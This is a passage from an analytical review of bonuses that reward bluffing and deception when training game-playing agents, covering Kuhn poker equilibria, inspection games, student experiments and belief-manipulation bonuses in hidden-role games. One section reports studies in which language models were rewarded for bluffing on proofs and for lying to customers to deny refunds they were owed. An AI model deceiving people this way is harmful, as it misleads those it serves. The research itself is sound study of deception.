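The second player now responds to the agent as well as possible, and the agent responds in turn, until neither can gain by changing strategy. As in the unmodified game, α and *k* are the probabilities that the first player bets with the Jack and with the King, *q* is the probability that the first player calls with the Queen after checking, and *b* is the probability that the second player bets with the Jack after a check.

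The second player gets no bonus, so calling with a Queen compares with folding it just as before. The two have the same expected value when the first player bets with a King three times as often as with a Jack, or *k* = 3α.

**The first player's Jack.** The agent will mix bluffing and checking only if they bring the same total reward, so

(1 − 3c)/2 + s(1 − c)/2 = 0, which gives c = (1 + s)/(3 + s).

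Without a bonus this is the usual 1/3. With a success bonus of 1 chip it is 1/2.

When the first player has the King, betting wins 1 chip from a Jack, which folds, and 1 + *c* on average from a Queen, for an average of 1 + *c*/2. Checking wins 1 + *b*/2 on average. After a check, the second player must still bet three Kings for every Jack, so *b* = 1/3. Since *c* is now above 1/3, betting the King is strictly better than checking it. The agent therefore bets every King, so *k* = 1 and α = 1/3.

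**The first player's Queen.** When the first player always bets the King, a second player who holds the Jack and sees a check knows that the first player has the Queen. Bluffing then earns 1 − 3*q* and checking earns −1, so the two are equal at *q* = 2/3.

The agent's average chips with each card are:

- Jack: ⅔(−1) + ⅓ × (−(1 + 3c)/2) = −5/6 − c/2
- Queen: −1/3
- King: 1 + c/2

The terms in *c* cancel. The three results add up to −1/6, and dividing by three gives −1/18 of a chip per hand, the same as without a bonus. The extra calls add the same amount to the agent's losses from bluffing as to its winnings with Kings.

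Of the first player's original equilibrium strategies, a success bonus of any size selects the one that bluffs most here. The agent's play in the first seat therefore has an exploitability of zero, so the bonus doesn't make it a reckless bluffer.

The harm shows up in the second player's strategy. The second player learns to call with half its Queens because its opponent is paid to bluff, and this is too many against an opponent who gets no bonus. A first player who never bluffs and bets every King loses only 1/36 of a chip per hand against this strategy, half the usual loss. An agent trained by self-play learns both seats, so it would carry this habit into games against opponents who get no bonus.

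**The attempt bonus.** With an attempt bonus the Jack's condition becomes (1 − 3c)/2 + *a* = 0, so

c = (1 + 2a)/3.

The other steps are unchanged, and the agent again bluffs with a third of its Jacks and averages −1/18. This result holds only while the opponent can call more often. At *a* = 1 the opponent already calls with every Queen, so it can't discourage bluffing any further. When *a* is above 1, the agent bets every Jack, loses 2 chips each time, and averages −1/3 with the Queen and 3/2 with the King. Its average is then (−2 − 1/3 + 3/2)/3 = −5/18 per hand, five times the usual loss.

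| Bonus | Opponent's calling rate with the Queen | Share of Jacks the agent bluffs with | Agent's chips per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0 to 1/3 | −1/18 |
| Success bonus of 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | −1/18 |
| Success bonus of 9 | 5/6 | 1/3 | −1/18 |
| Attempt bonus of 0.25 | 1/2 | 1/3 | −1/18 |
| Attempt bonus of 0.9 | 93% | 1/3 | −1/18 |
| Attempt bonus of 1.1 | 100% | All | −5/18 |

If a designer raised the attempt bonus gradually, the agent's bluffing and winnings would stay the same up to 1 chip, and then its play would collapse. The only warning would be a change in the opponent's calling rate.

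### The same result for crime and policing

The payment for bluffing leaves the bluffing rate at 1/3 and changes only how often the opponent calls. Tsebelis (1990) described the same effect in a model of crime. In *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, he treated offenders and police as players in a game and concluded that, under a wide range of conditions, a harsher penalty reduces how often the police enforce the law at equilibrium but doesn't change how often people offend.

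Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, give the standard version. A citizen gains something from a crime but pays a larger penalty if an inspector checks. The inspector pays a cost to check and earns a larger reward for catching a crime. Each side must make the other indifferent, so

crime rate = cost of inspecting ÷ reward for a catch,

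inspection rate = gain from crime ÷ penalty.

The citizen's gain and penalty affect only the inspection rate. In poker, bluffing corresponds to crime and calling to inspection, so a bonus for bluffing makes the opponent call more often. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) uses another game with this property, an asymmetric version of matching pennies. Raising one of the row player's prizes from 2 units to 8 leaves that player's own equilibrium mix at 1/2, but lowers the column player's probability of choosing the side with the big prize from 1/2 to 1/8.

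Tsebelis recommends reducing crime by changing the payoffs of the police. The equivalent in Kuhn poker is to pay the second player *d* chips for each bluff it catches with the Queen. Calling with the Queen then earns an average of [(2 + d)α − 2k]/(α + k), which equals the −1 from folding when *k* = (3 + d)α. If the first player bets every King, it can bluff with only 1/(3 + d) of its Jacks. A payment of 1 chip therefore cuts bluffing from one Jack in three to one in four. A designer who wanted more bluffing would have to fine the second player for catching bluffs instead.

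The effect of incentives also depends on the order of play. In *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, Andreozzi (2004) let the inspector commit to a policy before the citizen chooses, and found that stronger incentives to enforce the law then increase the number of offences. Agents in self-play adjust to each other without either committing first, so the simpler model describes them better.

People don't follow the prediction very well. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play an inspection game for money, in which half could steal from each other and the other half could pay to inspect them. A theft gained 5 points, and the penalty was 6 points in some rounds and 25 in others. One experiment started with the low penalty and the other with the high one. The ranges in the table cover the middle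 half of the rates in individual rounds:

| | Predicted, low penalty | Observed, low penalty | Predicted, high penalty | Observed, high penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 50% | 54–66% and 64–72% | 50% | 33–46% and 44–52% |
| Inspection | 83% | 48–56% and 54–64% | 20% | 31–40% and 42–56% |

The harsher penalty reduced inspection by much less than predicted, and it also reduced theft. Rauhut and Junker explain this with simulated players who learn how often the other side offends or inspects. Players who used this information without error matched the equilibrium on average, but those with random errors in their estimates or decisions responded more to their own payoffs and less to the other side's.

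The paradox depends on both sides trying to outsmart each other, according to Rauhut's *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (2015). If they do, each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour. With a bluff bonus, the agent will therefore keep bluffing with one Jack in three only in the best case. If its training partner adapts slowly or makes errors, the partner won't call often enough to cancel the bonus, and the agent will bluff too much.

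### Paying one side only

The guarantees of equilibrium play in two-player poker hold because the game is zero-sum. A bonus for bluffing rewards one player without taking anything from the other, so the game is no longer zero-sum and the guarantees no longer apply.

Suppose the success bonus is 1 chip and both players have settled at the equilibrium above. The agent bluffs in 1/9 of its hands. The opponent holds a Queen in half of those hands and folds it half the time, so the agent collects 1/36 in bonuses per hand and its total reward is −1/18 + 1/36 = −1/36. If the opponent starts calling with every Queen, its average chip winnings don't change, because the agent bets three Kings for every Jack, which makes calling and folding equally good. But the agent gets no more bonuses, so its total falls to −1/18. In a zero-sum game, an opponent can't do this to an agent playing an equilibrium strategy,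 because it could lower the agent's reward only by raising its own, and at equilibrium it can't raise its own by changing strategy.

A designer could try to fix this by subtracting the agent's bonus from the opponent's reward. With an attempt bonus, the deduction wouldn't change play, because the agent has already bluffed when the opponent decides whether to call, and the deduction is the same either way. The game therefore has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game with different payoffs, so the attempt bonus does less damage to the theory. However, the guarantee then covers chips plus bonuses, so an agent with an attempt bonus of 1.1 can play that game perfectly and still lose 5/18 of a chip per hand.

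Charging for a success bonus does change play. Folding the Queen now costs 1 chip plus *s* if the first player was bluffing. Folding and calling are equal when

2(α − k)/(α + k) = −1 − sα/(α + k), or k = (3 + s)α.

With *s* = 1, the agent bluffs with one Jack in four, down from one in three. Rewarding successful bluffs makes the agent bluff less often because the opponent has more reason to call.

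Some reward changes unrelated to bluffing routinely subtract from one player's reward whatever they add to the other's. In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) studied a penalty of this kind, which later helped to train DeepNash. The game remains zero-sum under the penalty, but its equilibrium still shifts. Unlike a fixed bluff bonus, the penalty fades as training goes on.

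### Cycles on the way to equilibrium

Play could settle at the equilibria with a bonus, but an agent won't necessarily reach them. Self-play can cycle as it does without a bonus, but around a different point. With a success bonus of 1 chip, the agent bluffs more when the opponent calls with fewer than half its Queens and bluffs less when the opponent calls with more than half. The opponent calls more whenever the agent bets more than one Jack for every three Kings.

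Perolat, Munos and colleagues prove that under a common family of learning rules, play in a zero-sum hidden-information game keeps returning close to where it started if the game's equilibrium gives every action a nonzero probability. Kuhn poker doesn't meet the equilibrium condition, since nobody should ever call with a Jack, but Reddi and colleagues saw their agents oscillate there even without a bonus.

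In the inspection game, Ishikawa and Fontanari show that the crime rate in a very large population cycles around the equilibrium forever, and that its average over a full cycle is exactly the equilibrium rate. The payoffs that don't affect this average still have a big effect on the swings. In one of their examples, the equilibrium crime rate is 25%, but with a very large penalty the rate climbs to nearly 100% at the top of each cycle. In small populations, chance eventually wipes out one of the strategies and the cycle stops, so the size of the penalty matters after all. The players in that model can't bring back a strategy that nobody uses, because they only copy each other, but a game-playing agent that still tries random moves can.

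The swings matter because, as Savcı (2026) points out in *GARIP*, designers normally keep the network they have at the end of training rather than an average of all the earlier ones. If training stops at the wrong moment, the saved agent could bluff with nearly every Jack or none. Savcı damps the swings by pulling the agent towards a running average of its own past policies. At one pair of comparable settings, none of 40 training runs with this method collapsed into easily exploited play, while 10 of 40 did with the periodically updated reference policies that DeepNash used. The averaging makes learning steadier, but if the reward includes a bonus for bluffing, the agent still settles on play that suits the bonus.

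Learning can also get stuck. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a run of *fictitious play*, in which each player responds to the other's average past behaviour, on ordinary Kuhn poker. Its exploitability stayed near 0.33 chips. The program treated the opponent's possible cards as equally likely even after a bet, so it couldn't learn what bets reveal. Such a player calls with every Queen. An agent trained against it would never earn a bonus for successful bluffs and would learn that bluffing is useless.

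### Prolonging the game to collect bonuses

A Kuhn poker hand ends after two or three moves, so the agent can collect at most one bonus per hand. A game of Cheat can go on much longer, so a bonus for each lie gives the agent a reason to avoid winning.

Suppose a win is worth 10 points, the discount factor is 0.99, and the agent can expect *e* points in bonuses on each turn that it keeps lying. If it lies forever, its return is

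e + 0.99e + 0.99²e + … = e/(1 − 0.99) = 100e.

Winning now is worth 10 points, so lying forever is better once *e* exceeds 0.1. If the agent collects a success bonus of 0.5 on 30% of its turns, it averages 0.15 per turn. Lying forever is then worth 15 points, 50% more than winning.

A time limit doesn't remove the incentive to delay winning. With discounting, putting off a win by one turn reduces its value from 10 to 9.9. If a turn of lying adds more than 0.1 in reward and the win will still be available next turn, the agent should wait, so it would win only on the last turn allowed. Without discounting, a delayed win keeps its full value, so any bonus is enough to make waiting worthwhile.

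The threshold is higher if waiting is risky. If an opponent has a 5% chance of winning first each turn, and the loser gets nothing, putting off the win by one turn lowers the expected return by 10 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 10, or about 0.6 points. A lower discount factor also raises the threshold. At 0.9, the threshold without risk is 1 point per turn, but a win 20 turns away would then add little to the agent's return.

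An agent in Cheat needs cards to keep lying. Each successful lie leaves it with fewer, but getting caught gives it more because the liar has to pick up the pile. An attempt bonus rewards caught lies too, so the agent can lie carelessly and take the cards back. With a success bonus, it has to get away with some lies to earn the bonus and be caught in others to regain cards. In self-play the copies usually receive the same bonuses, so a losing player also gains from a longer game, and no player has a reason to end it.

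The version of Cheat in Reddi and colleagues' library has several features that could encourage agents to prolong games to collect points. Its rules don't force a game to end before the time limit, players get points during play, and the researchers trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.99. The agents failed to break even against a fixed opponent, which the researchers attributed to games that ran out of time and counted as draws. But the same thing happened in Kemps, a team card game in the library that can also go on indefinitely but gives rewards only at the end, so the result in Cheat isn't good evidence that the agents were prolonging games to collect points.

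## Experiments that paid agents for bluffing

Only one public experiment seems to have tested a bluff bonus directly, by training poker agents with and without it. This student project found that the bonus helped, but it measured hands won rather than chips won. Other experiments forced agents to bluff or rewarded them for something else, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effect of a bluff bonus.

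### A bluff bonus in Texas Hold'em

In 2025 two students in a reinforcement learning course at Stanford University trained agents to play two-player Texas Hold'em. Each player combines two private cards with up to five shared cards, and there are four rounds of betting. The game reward came at the end of the hand, when the winner gained half the raised chips and the loser lost the same amount.

The students added an attempt bonus and a success bonus. When the agent bet or raised, the program estimated the strength of the agent's hand by playing out 20 random deals, and labelled the move a bluff if the estimate was low. Each labelled bluff earned the attempt bonus immediately. If the agent won the hand, it also earned a success bonus of 0.2 times its winnings.

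Twenty deals give only a rough estimate. For a hand that wins 35% of the time, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so the program would sometimes have classified a middling hand as weak.

The attempt bonus was large compared with the points at stake in a small pot. Suppose the bonus is 2 points and the agent bluffs once in a hand with 4 raised chips. If the agent wins, it gets 2 points for the hand, 2 for the attempt and 0.4 for the success. If it loses, the attempt bonus cancels the 2-point loss, so a failed bluff in a small pot carries no net penalty. An agent that bluffs in several betting rounds collects the bonus each time. In a hand with 100 raised chips, the agent wins or loses 50 points, so the bonus hardly matters.

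Each agent trained for 10,000 hands against three opponents in turn: one that played at random, one with a fixed trained policy, and one that kept learning. A second network predicted the opponent's next action and passed the prediction to the agent. The students ran each setting five times, then tested the agents over 1,000 hands against a strong opponent:

| Attempt bonus | Hands won | Bluff success |
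|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.1% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 63.9% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 65.2% | 0.5% |
| 1.5 | 78.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 80.5% | 20.9% |
| 2.5 | 63.4% | 7.6% |

The students concluded that a bonus of about 2 works best and that it encourages calculated risks rather than random aggression. The table supports the claim that some agents with a bonus won more hands in this test, but it doesn't establish that they played better poker or bluffed better.

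### Why the win rates are hard to interpret

An agent can win most of its hands and still lose chips. If it wins 2 chips in each of 80 hands and loses 10 chips in each of 20, it is down 40 chips after 100 hands. Frequent raising can produce this pattern, because opponents fold most of their weak hands and call with their strong ones.

The agents seem to have played this way. During training with a bonus of 1, the agent entered about 99% of hands and raised in about 98% before any shared cards appeared. An agent that raises this often isn't choosing when to bluff. An opponent learns almost nothing about its cards from its first raise, so a patient opponent could wait for a good hand and call.

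In a separate comparison from the same project, adding the network that predicts the opponent's actions raised the agent's win rate against the strongest training opponent from 33.9% to 53.1%, but raised its average training score only from 0.468 to 0.475. That average may also reflect games against weaker opponents.

The bluffing figures don't explain the win rates either. As the bonus rose from 0 to 1, bluff success fell while the win rate went up. The agent with a bonus of 1.5 had almost the same bluff success as the agent with no bonus, yet its win rate was 19 percentage points higher.

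It is also unclear what those success figures measure. The students counted a bluff as successful if the opponent folded or the agent won the hand anyway, so a called bluff could still succeed through a lucky card. Even weak hands win a fair number of showdowns, which makes a success rate of 0.5% implausibly low. During training, 85% of the bluffs by the agent with a bonus of 2 succeeded. The test figures may be shares of all hands, or the code may contain a mistake.

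The test opponent came from the training run with a bonus of 2, which favoured the agent with that bonus because only that agent had practised against it. This can't fully explain the agent's result, since the agent with a bonus of 1.5 did nearly as well. But familiarity with an opponent can matter a lot for deception. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes language models that trained on games with secret roles. The players hiding their roles raised their win rate from 51.9% to 74.4% against the model they had trained against, but stayed at 37.5% against a different model. The majority side, which has to find them, improved by about 16 points against both.

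The main problem with the poker table is that it includes no measure of how much the five training runs differed, so it's unclear whether a new set of runs would give the same ranking. Sampling error is a smaller concern. The standard error of a win rate over 1,000 hands is about 1.5 percentage points, so the gap between 59.1% and 80.5% is too large to be explained by lucky deals. The win rate rises by 13 points between bonuses of 1 and 1.5, then falls by 17 between 2 and 2.5. These changes could be real thresholds, like the sudden collapse in Kuhn poker when the attempt bonus passes 1 chip, or they could be differences between runs.

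Other parts of the training changed the win rate more than the bonus did. Removing the network that predicts the opponent's actions lowered the win rate from 80.5% to 43.0%. Matching figures suggest that the agent without this network also had a bonus of 2. If so, it did worse than the agent that had the network and no bonus. An agent trained only against the random opponent won 22.1% of its test hands, compared with 65.2% for one trained against all three opponents in turn.

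The agent with no bonus may not have trained for long enough. It hardly bluffed, whereas the Leduc Hold'em agents of Začiragić and colleagues raised with weak cards without a bonus for doing so. Those agents played a smaller game and trained for ten times as many hands. A longer run in Texas Hold'em would help show whether the bonus leads to better play or only gets the agent to bluff sooner.

### A reward for following advice

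The students also tried coaching the agent with a language model, Mistral Medium. After each hand, the model read a summary of the agent's play and wrote brief advice, which the program converted into numbers and gave to the agent. With a bluff bonus of 1, the coached agent entered about 74% of hands, fewer than before, and won 70.5% of its test hands, up from 65.2%.

They then rewarded the agent for following the advice. The language model scored the agent's obedience from −5 to 5, and the program multiplied the score by 10 and added it to the reward for the hand. The scores soon settled at −5, which meant a penalty of 50 points after every hand, as much as losing a hand with 100 raised chips. Because the penalty no longer varied, it gave the agent no information about which moves to change.

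Next, the students applied the score only after lost hands, where it stayed between −4 and −5. The resulting agent won 66.8% of its test hands and attempted no bluffs. This was odd, because five of the ten pieces of advice the students could recover from their records were to bluff more often.

The students blame the randomness of poker, since advice based on one hand may not suit the next. The size of the penalty probably contributed too. An extra loss of 40 to 50 points far outweighs a bluff bonus of 1 and most differences in chips, so the agent was learning mainly to avoid losing hands. It is less clear why that would eliminate bluffing altogether, because a successful bluff also avoids a loss.

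### Forcing an agent to bluff

Rewarding an agent for bluffing helps only if it should bluff more than it already does. Ditu tested this in *Skull and Roses* by making an agent bluff at a fixed rate. Each player has three rose cards and one skull, and lays some of them face down in a stack. Players then bid on how many cards they can turn over without finding a skull. The highest bidder must turn over their own stack first, from the top, and then the opponent's cards.

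A player with a skull on top can't fulfil any bid, but can bid 1 and hope that the opponent bids higher, turns over that skull and loses. Ditu made one agent try this bluff 60% of the time when its top card was a skull, which came to about 15% of all rounds. Its opponent learned from the game reward alone. Over 100 simulations of 1,000 rounds each, the bluffing agent won about 505 rounds per simulation and the opponent about 495 (p = 0.00028).

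The effect was small, with about 150 bluffs producing roughly 5 more wins than an even split. Still, the agent learning from the game reward seems to have missed a useful bluff, at least after only 1,000 rounds. The opponent also failed to learn a defence in that time, though it might have with more practice.

When Ditu let the agent bluff regardless of its top card, more frequent bluffing led to fewer wins. An equal attempt bonus for both kinds of bluff would have encouraged the harmful ones too.

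Ditu had also tried several rewards with a heavier penalty for failed bluffs, and found no difference in the results. No other part of the project varied the reward for bluffing, and Ditu mentions these trials only in passing in the thesis.

In another test, Ditu banned one agent from bluffing, and the wins stayed almost exactly even. Ditu took this to mean that the agents rarely bluffed on their own. But in the simplified code printed in the thesis, the ban can never lower a bid. If the full program had the same fault, the test compared two agents that were both free to bluff, so their wins would be about even however often they bluffed.

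### Extra rewards that led to passive play

Reddi and colleagues trained their Cheat agents on twice as much play as the fixed opponent, but the agents still failed to break even against it. To explain this, the researchers point to the games that ran out of time and the difficulty of predicting when opponents are lying. They did not train agents on the winner's bonus alone, so the experiment doesn't test whether the extra points during play contributed to the failure.

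Wang and Soatto's *MiniHedgemony* compared a game's own reward with altered versions, none of which rewarded deception. The game is a simplified version of a RAND Corporation war game in which two sides divide limited resources over 20 turns. Both sides move at the same time, and each sees only part of the situation.

The agents first trained against an opponent that followed fixed rules, then against earlier versions of the other side. With the game's own reward, later versions consistently beat earlier ones over about 50 generations. The attacking side's Elo rating rose from below 300 to nearly 1,600, and the defending side's rose from about 1,000 to nearly 2,000.

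Wang and Soatto also tried one reward that penalized bad outcomes more heavily and another that penalized the agent for its actions, hoping to produce cautious or economical play. Instead, many games ran out of time, and in some runs both sides learned to protect their scores and avoid damaging fights. The researchers think the game already rewarded caution, so the altered rewards counted it twice.

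That explanation is plausible, but Wang and Soatto didn't test it, for example by removing the game's own incentives for caution. The agents with altered rewards never improved steadily, so they couldn't compare the agents' styles of play as planned. The result shows that an extra reward can spoil self-play, but not that a reward for bluffing would make agents passive. The Hold'em agent with a bonus of 1 was far from passive.

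### Paying for a move or for its effect

*Adapting Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Boss Fights in Hollow Knight* (Lee, 2023) offers a clearer comparison, although the video game it studies has no bluffing. Lee trained agents to fight a computer-controlled enemy and gave them 1,000 points for a win. Some agents also earned 1 point for each attacking move, whether or not it hit, which resembles an attempt bonus. Others earned up to 500 points for damaging the enemy and lost 50 each time they got hurt.

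| Reward | Wins in the first 300 fights | Wins in the last 300 fights |
|---|---|---|
| Win only | 22 | 177 |
| Win and attacking moves | 0 | 0 |
| Win and damage | 162 | 205 |
| Win, damage and attacking moves | 215 | 201 |

The agent rewarded for winning and for attacking moves won none of its 1,000 fights. Lee explains that it learned to collect points for attacking and, without a win, could not learn that winning was worth 1,000. The points for attacking did no harm when the agent was also rewarded for damage, and they may have sped up its early learning.

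By the end, the agent with all three rewards was not clearly better than the agent rewarded only for winning (p = 0.052). The extra rewards mostly saved time. However, Lee trained each agent only once, so one agent's complete failure might partly be bad luck. The damage reward worked well here because damaging the enemy is a necessary step towards a win. A successful bluff in poker is a less reliable sign of progress, since an agent can win small pots by bluffing too often and lose more in the large ones.

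In another student project, agents learned Liar's Bar, a card game where a player who is caught lying or wrongly accuses someone else risks elimination in simulated Russian roulette. Agents earned 1.2 points for winning and lost 0.2 for each turn at roulette. The students report that this penalty sped up learning and raised the final win rate by about 15%. The penalty isn't a reward for deception, because it discourages both careless lies and careless accusations.

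A designer can also reward good moves without singling out bluffs. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) describes a language model that learned Leduc Hold'em with rewards for matching the recommendations of a solver, a program that calculates near-equilibrium play. The model was also rewarded for using the solver correctly and for formatting its answers. Removing the reward for matching the solver hurt its play the most. That reward covers bluffs, calls and folds together, so the agent gains nothing by bluffing where the solver would not. However, the designer needs a solver that already plays well.

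### Rewarding language models for lies and bluffs

Experiments outside games have varied the payment for dishonest answers more directly. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a language model faces logic problems in which some statements have no proof. Claiming that such a statement is provable is a bluff, and it earns a certain reward *b*. The honest alternative is to attempt a refutation, which earns *r* if it works and nothing if it fails. If an attempt works with probability *p*, the paper's simplest prediction is that honesty survives training when

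pr > b.

When *r* = 1 and *p* = 0.3, any bluff reward above 0.3 pushes the model towards bluffing, as an attempt bonus does in poker.

Rewarding successful lies may have a different effect. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested language models as customer service agents. The researchers first checked that a model knew what a customer was entitled to, such as a refund, and then gave it a business reason to refuse. In most cases, a lie counted as successful if the simulated customer didn't catch it and didn't get what the company owed.

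Training that graded the models on deception did not clearly change how often they lied when they had a business reason to, but it made their lies more successful in control conversations, where they had no such reason. The finding is tentative because the training experiments covered only a few models and a modest number of conversations. If it also holds for games, a designer could reward successful bluffs, see no change in the bluffing rate, and wrongly conclude that the reward had no effect.

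## Paying an agent for the false beliefs it causes

In many games, whether a move is a bluff depends on who can see it and what they already know. A soldier walking north across a map, for example, may mislead everyone watching or nobody. This would make a bluff detector very hard to write. A designer can instead give the agent a belief bonus, which depends on how far a move shifts an opponent's estimate away from the truth.

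An attempt bonus rewards even bluffs that reveal the deception, and a success bonus rewards folds that may have nothing to do with a false belief. A belief bonus avoids both faults, but the program has to estimate what the opponent believes, and if the estimate is bad, it will reward the wrong moves.

### Bayesian belief manipulation

*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) introduces a belief bonus for games in which players have secret roles. The method, called *Bayesian belief manipulation*, assumes that the other players know how each role tends to play and use Bayes's rule to work out who has which role.

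Suppose a red soldier is about to move while a blue soldier, who doesn't know the red soldier's role, looks on. The program calculates the bonus in four steps:

1. It estimates what the blue soldier thinks the red soldier can see.
2. It estimates how likely a red, a green and a blue soldier with that view would each be to make the move.
3. It divides the probability for the true role by the average over all three roles, weighted by how likely the blue soldier currently thinks each role is.
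4. It takes minus the logarithm of the result.

In symbols,

ρ = π_red(a) / [b_red π_red(a) + b_green π_green(a) + b_blue π_blue(a)],

bonus = −log ρ.

Here π_red(a) is the probability that a red soldier makes move *a*, and b_red is the observer's current belief that this soldier is red. The ratio ρ is called the *Bayes factor* because Bayes's rule multiplies the observer's belief in the true role by this number. A move with ρ below 1 lowers that belief and receives a positive bonus, while a move with ρ above 1 raises it and receives a penalty.

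The first step matters because the same move can look suspicious or innocent. Suppose the red soldier shoots east at a general the blue team wants to protect. The shot gives the red soldier away if the blue soldier knows that the red soldier can see the general, but it may not raise suspicion if the blue soldier doesn't know the general is there.

The probabilities in this example are made up. The blue soldier knows that the five other soldiers are one red, one green and three blue, so it starts by believing that each of them has a 20% chance of being red, a 20% chance of being green and a 60% chance of being blue.

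| Move | Chance if red | Chance if green | Chance if blue | ρ | New belief in red | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying close to a blue soldier | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 5% | 1.39 |
| Shooting towards the general | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 4 | 80% | −1.39 |
| Stepping around a tree | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 20% | 0 |

For the first move, the weighted average is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.4, so ρ = 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

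Reconstructing everything each observer has seen would take a lot of computing, so Aitchison and colleagues train a network to skip that step and predict what an observer expects the agent to do in each role. The network learns during training from the other agents' actual predictions. The agent doesn't need the network after training, because only the bonus depends on it.

### Moves that earn nothing

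The bonus is close to zero when the observer already knows the truth. If the blue soldier is 99% sure that the other soldier is red, staying close to a blue soldier earns only about 0.04, compared with 1.39 in the table. The agent also has little reason to keep pretending when nobody is around. The program ignores dead players and a random 90% of the players who can't see the agent, since their estimates are mostly noise. Aitchison and colleagues acknowledge that this misses later evidence, such as a body that another soldier finds.

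The bonus is too large for some changes in belief. An agent gets 1.39 for lowering an observer's suspicion from 20% to 5%, and the same for lowering it from 1% to 0.25%, which would hardly change what the observer does. A bonus based on plain differences in probability would be 20 times as large for the first change as for the second. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* uses a measure of this kind. It takes the distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth after a conversation, subtracts the distance at the start, and divides by the number of things the speaker said.

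The logarithm also has no upper limit. In the Kuhn equilibrium where the first player always bets the King, an opponent who sees a check rules out the King. Checking the King would then make ρ zero and the bonus infinite, so the agent would stop betting its best card. Aitchison and colleagues limit the raw bonus to between −20 and 20, then rescale it.

The bonus also can never average more than zero if the observer sees everything the agent sees and knows how it plays. In the same Kuhn equilibrium, the first player bets a Jack one time in three. Against a Queen, each bet halves the opponent's belief in the Jack and earns a bonus of 0.69, while each check doubles that belief and earns −0.69. The player checks twice as often as it bets, so the bonus averages −0.23. It can reach an average of zero only by playing the Jack exactly as the opponent expects an unknown card to be played.

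Against a well-informed observer, the bonus therefore rewards concealment. The agent can earn a positive average bonus only if the observer lacks some information, such as what the agent has seen or how its play has changed since the observer last learned about it.

### Rescue the General

Aitchison and colleagues tested the bonus in Rescue the General, a game they wrote for the purpose. Four blue soldiers must drag a general to the edge of a map, and moving him takes at least two of them. One red soldier tries to find the general and kill him first. One green soldier has no stake in the fight and scores by harvesting trees. The red soldier can see the roles of soldiers in view, but the others know only their own. The soldiers can't talk, so the red soldier can deceive the others only by moving and shooting as a blue or green soldier would.

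The red soldier scores 10 for killing the general, −10 if the blue team rescues him, and 5 if time runs out. It also got the belief bonus in four training runs, but not in four others. The researchers gave the bonus a weight of 0.5, which made it about a quarter of the red soldier's reward in early tests. They kept it that small so that the agent would still prioritize winning. They also phased it in over the first 10 million of each run's 300 million interactions so that the agent could learn the game first.

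| | No bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability that blue soldiers gave to players' true roles | 0.707 ± 0.07 | 0.617 ± 0.08 |
| Red soldier's average score | −8.71 | −7.21 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Aitchison and colleagues say that a blue soldier who knew its own role and otherwise relied on a head count would score 0.659. By that standard, the deceptive red soldiers left the blue team worse informed than if it had watched nothing.

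That conclusion is less certain than it looks. The interval around 0.617 includes 0.659, and the drop of 0.09 between the two groups is slightly smaller than its margin of error of about 0.11. The 0.659 is also hard to reproduce. With a full set of players, a head count gives a blue soldier 100% for itself, 60% for each of three teammates and 20% for each of the other two. These average 0.53, or 0.45 with the geometric average the researchers used for their results. Half the training games began with one soldier already eliminated, which changes the count somewhat. If the right benchmark is nearer 0.5, the blue team still learned something from watching.

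The effect on the score was small. If no games ran out of time, a score of −8.71 means the red soldier won about 6% of games, and −7.21 means about 14%. The difference was statistically significant but appeared only at the end of training. The blue team took longer to learn to win against deceptive opponents but eventually did about as well as before, presumably because it can rescue the general without being sure who is red.

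Aitchison and colleagues also calculated the bonus for players who never received it, to see which of them deceived others without being rewarded for it. The blue soldiers acted honestly, as expected, since they need to find their teammates. The red soldiers did not learn to deceive. The green soldiers started out honest and became more and more deceptive. The researchers suspect that red soldiers were posing as green, so green soldiers had to hide their role so the blue team wouldn't shoot them. This explanation doesn't fit the runs without a bonus very well, since the red soldiers in those runs hadn't learned to pose as anyone.

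The red soldiers are the best evidence so far that an agent trained only on the game reward can miss a useful deception. With the bonus, they learned a deception they hadn't found without it, and their score went up. But the gain was modest, and Aitchison and colleagues leave open whether deception was hard to learn or just not worth much to the red soldier in this game.

### A second test with worse results

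*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) tested the same kind of bonus in Rescue the General. The red soldier won 4.7% of games with the bonus (standard error 1.1 points) and 10.1% without it (standard error 4.2 points).

The same pattern appeared in Avalon, a five-player game in which two players are secretly spies. A leader proposes a team for each mission, everyone votes on the proposal, and a spy on the team can sabotage the mission. The side that wins three missions wins the game. As a spy, the agent won 24.3% of games with the bonus (standard error 9.8 points) and 34.3% without it (standard error 3.2 points).

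Both gaps could be due to chance. The gap is 5.4 points in Rescue the General, with a standard error of about 4.3, and 10 points in Avalon, with a standard error of about 10. The three Avalon runs with the bonus won 44%, 15% and 14% of games, while the three without it won 34%, 29% and 40%, so the best run with the bonus beat every run without it. The results give no sign that the bonus helps, but they don't establish that it hurts.

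Sane and colleagues think that an agent that tries to look innocent at every step becomes unnaturally cautious, and that observers learn to recognize the caution. This could well happen, but it is odd that the bonus wouldn't correct it. If observers associate caution with the red soldier, a cautious move has a ρ above 1 and should reduce the agent's reward. The explanation works only if the program's estimate of the observers is wrong or out of date. The win rates alone aren't enough to determine whether it was.

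Several other differences could explain why the two studies disagree:

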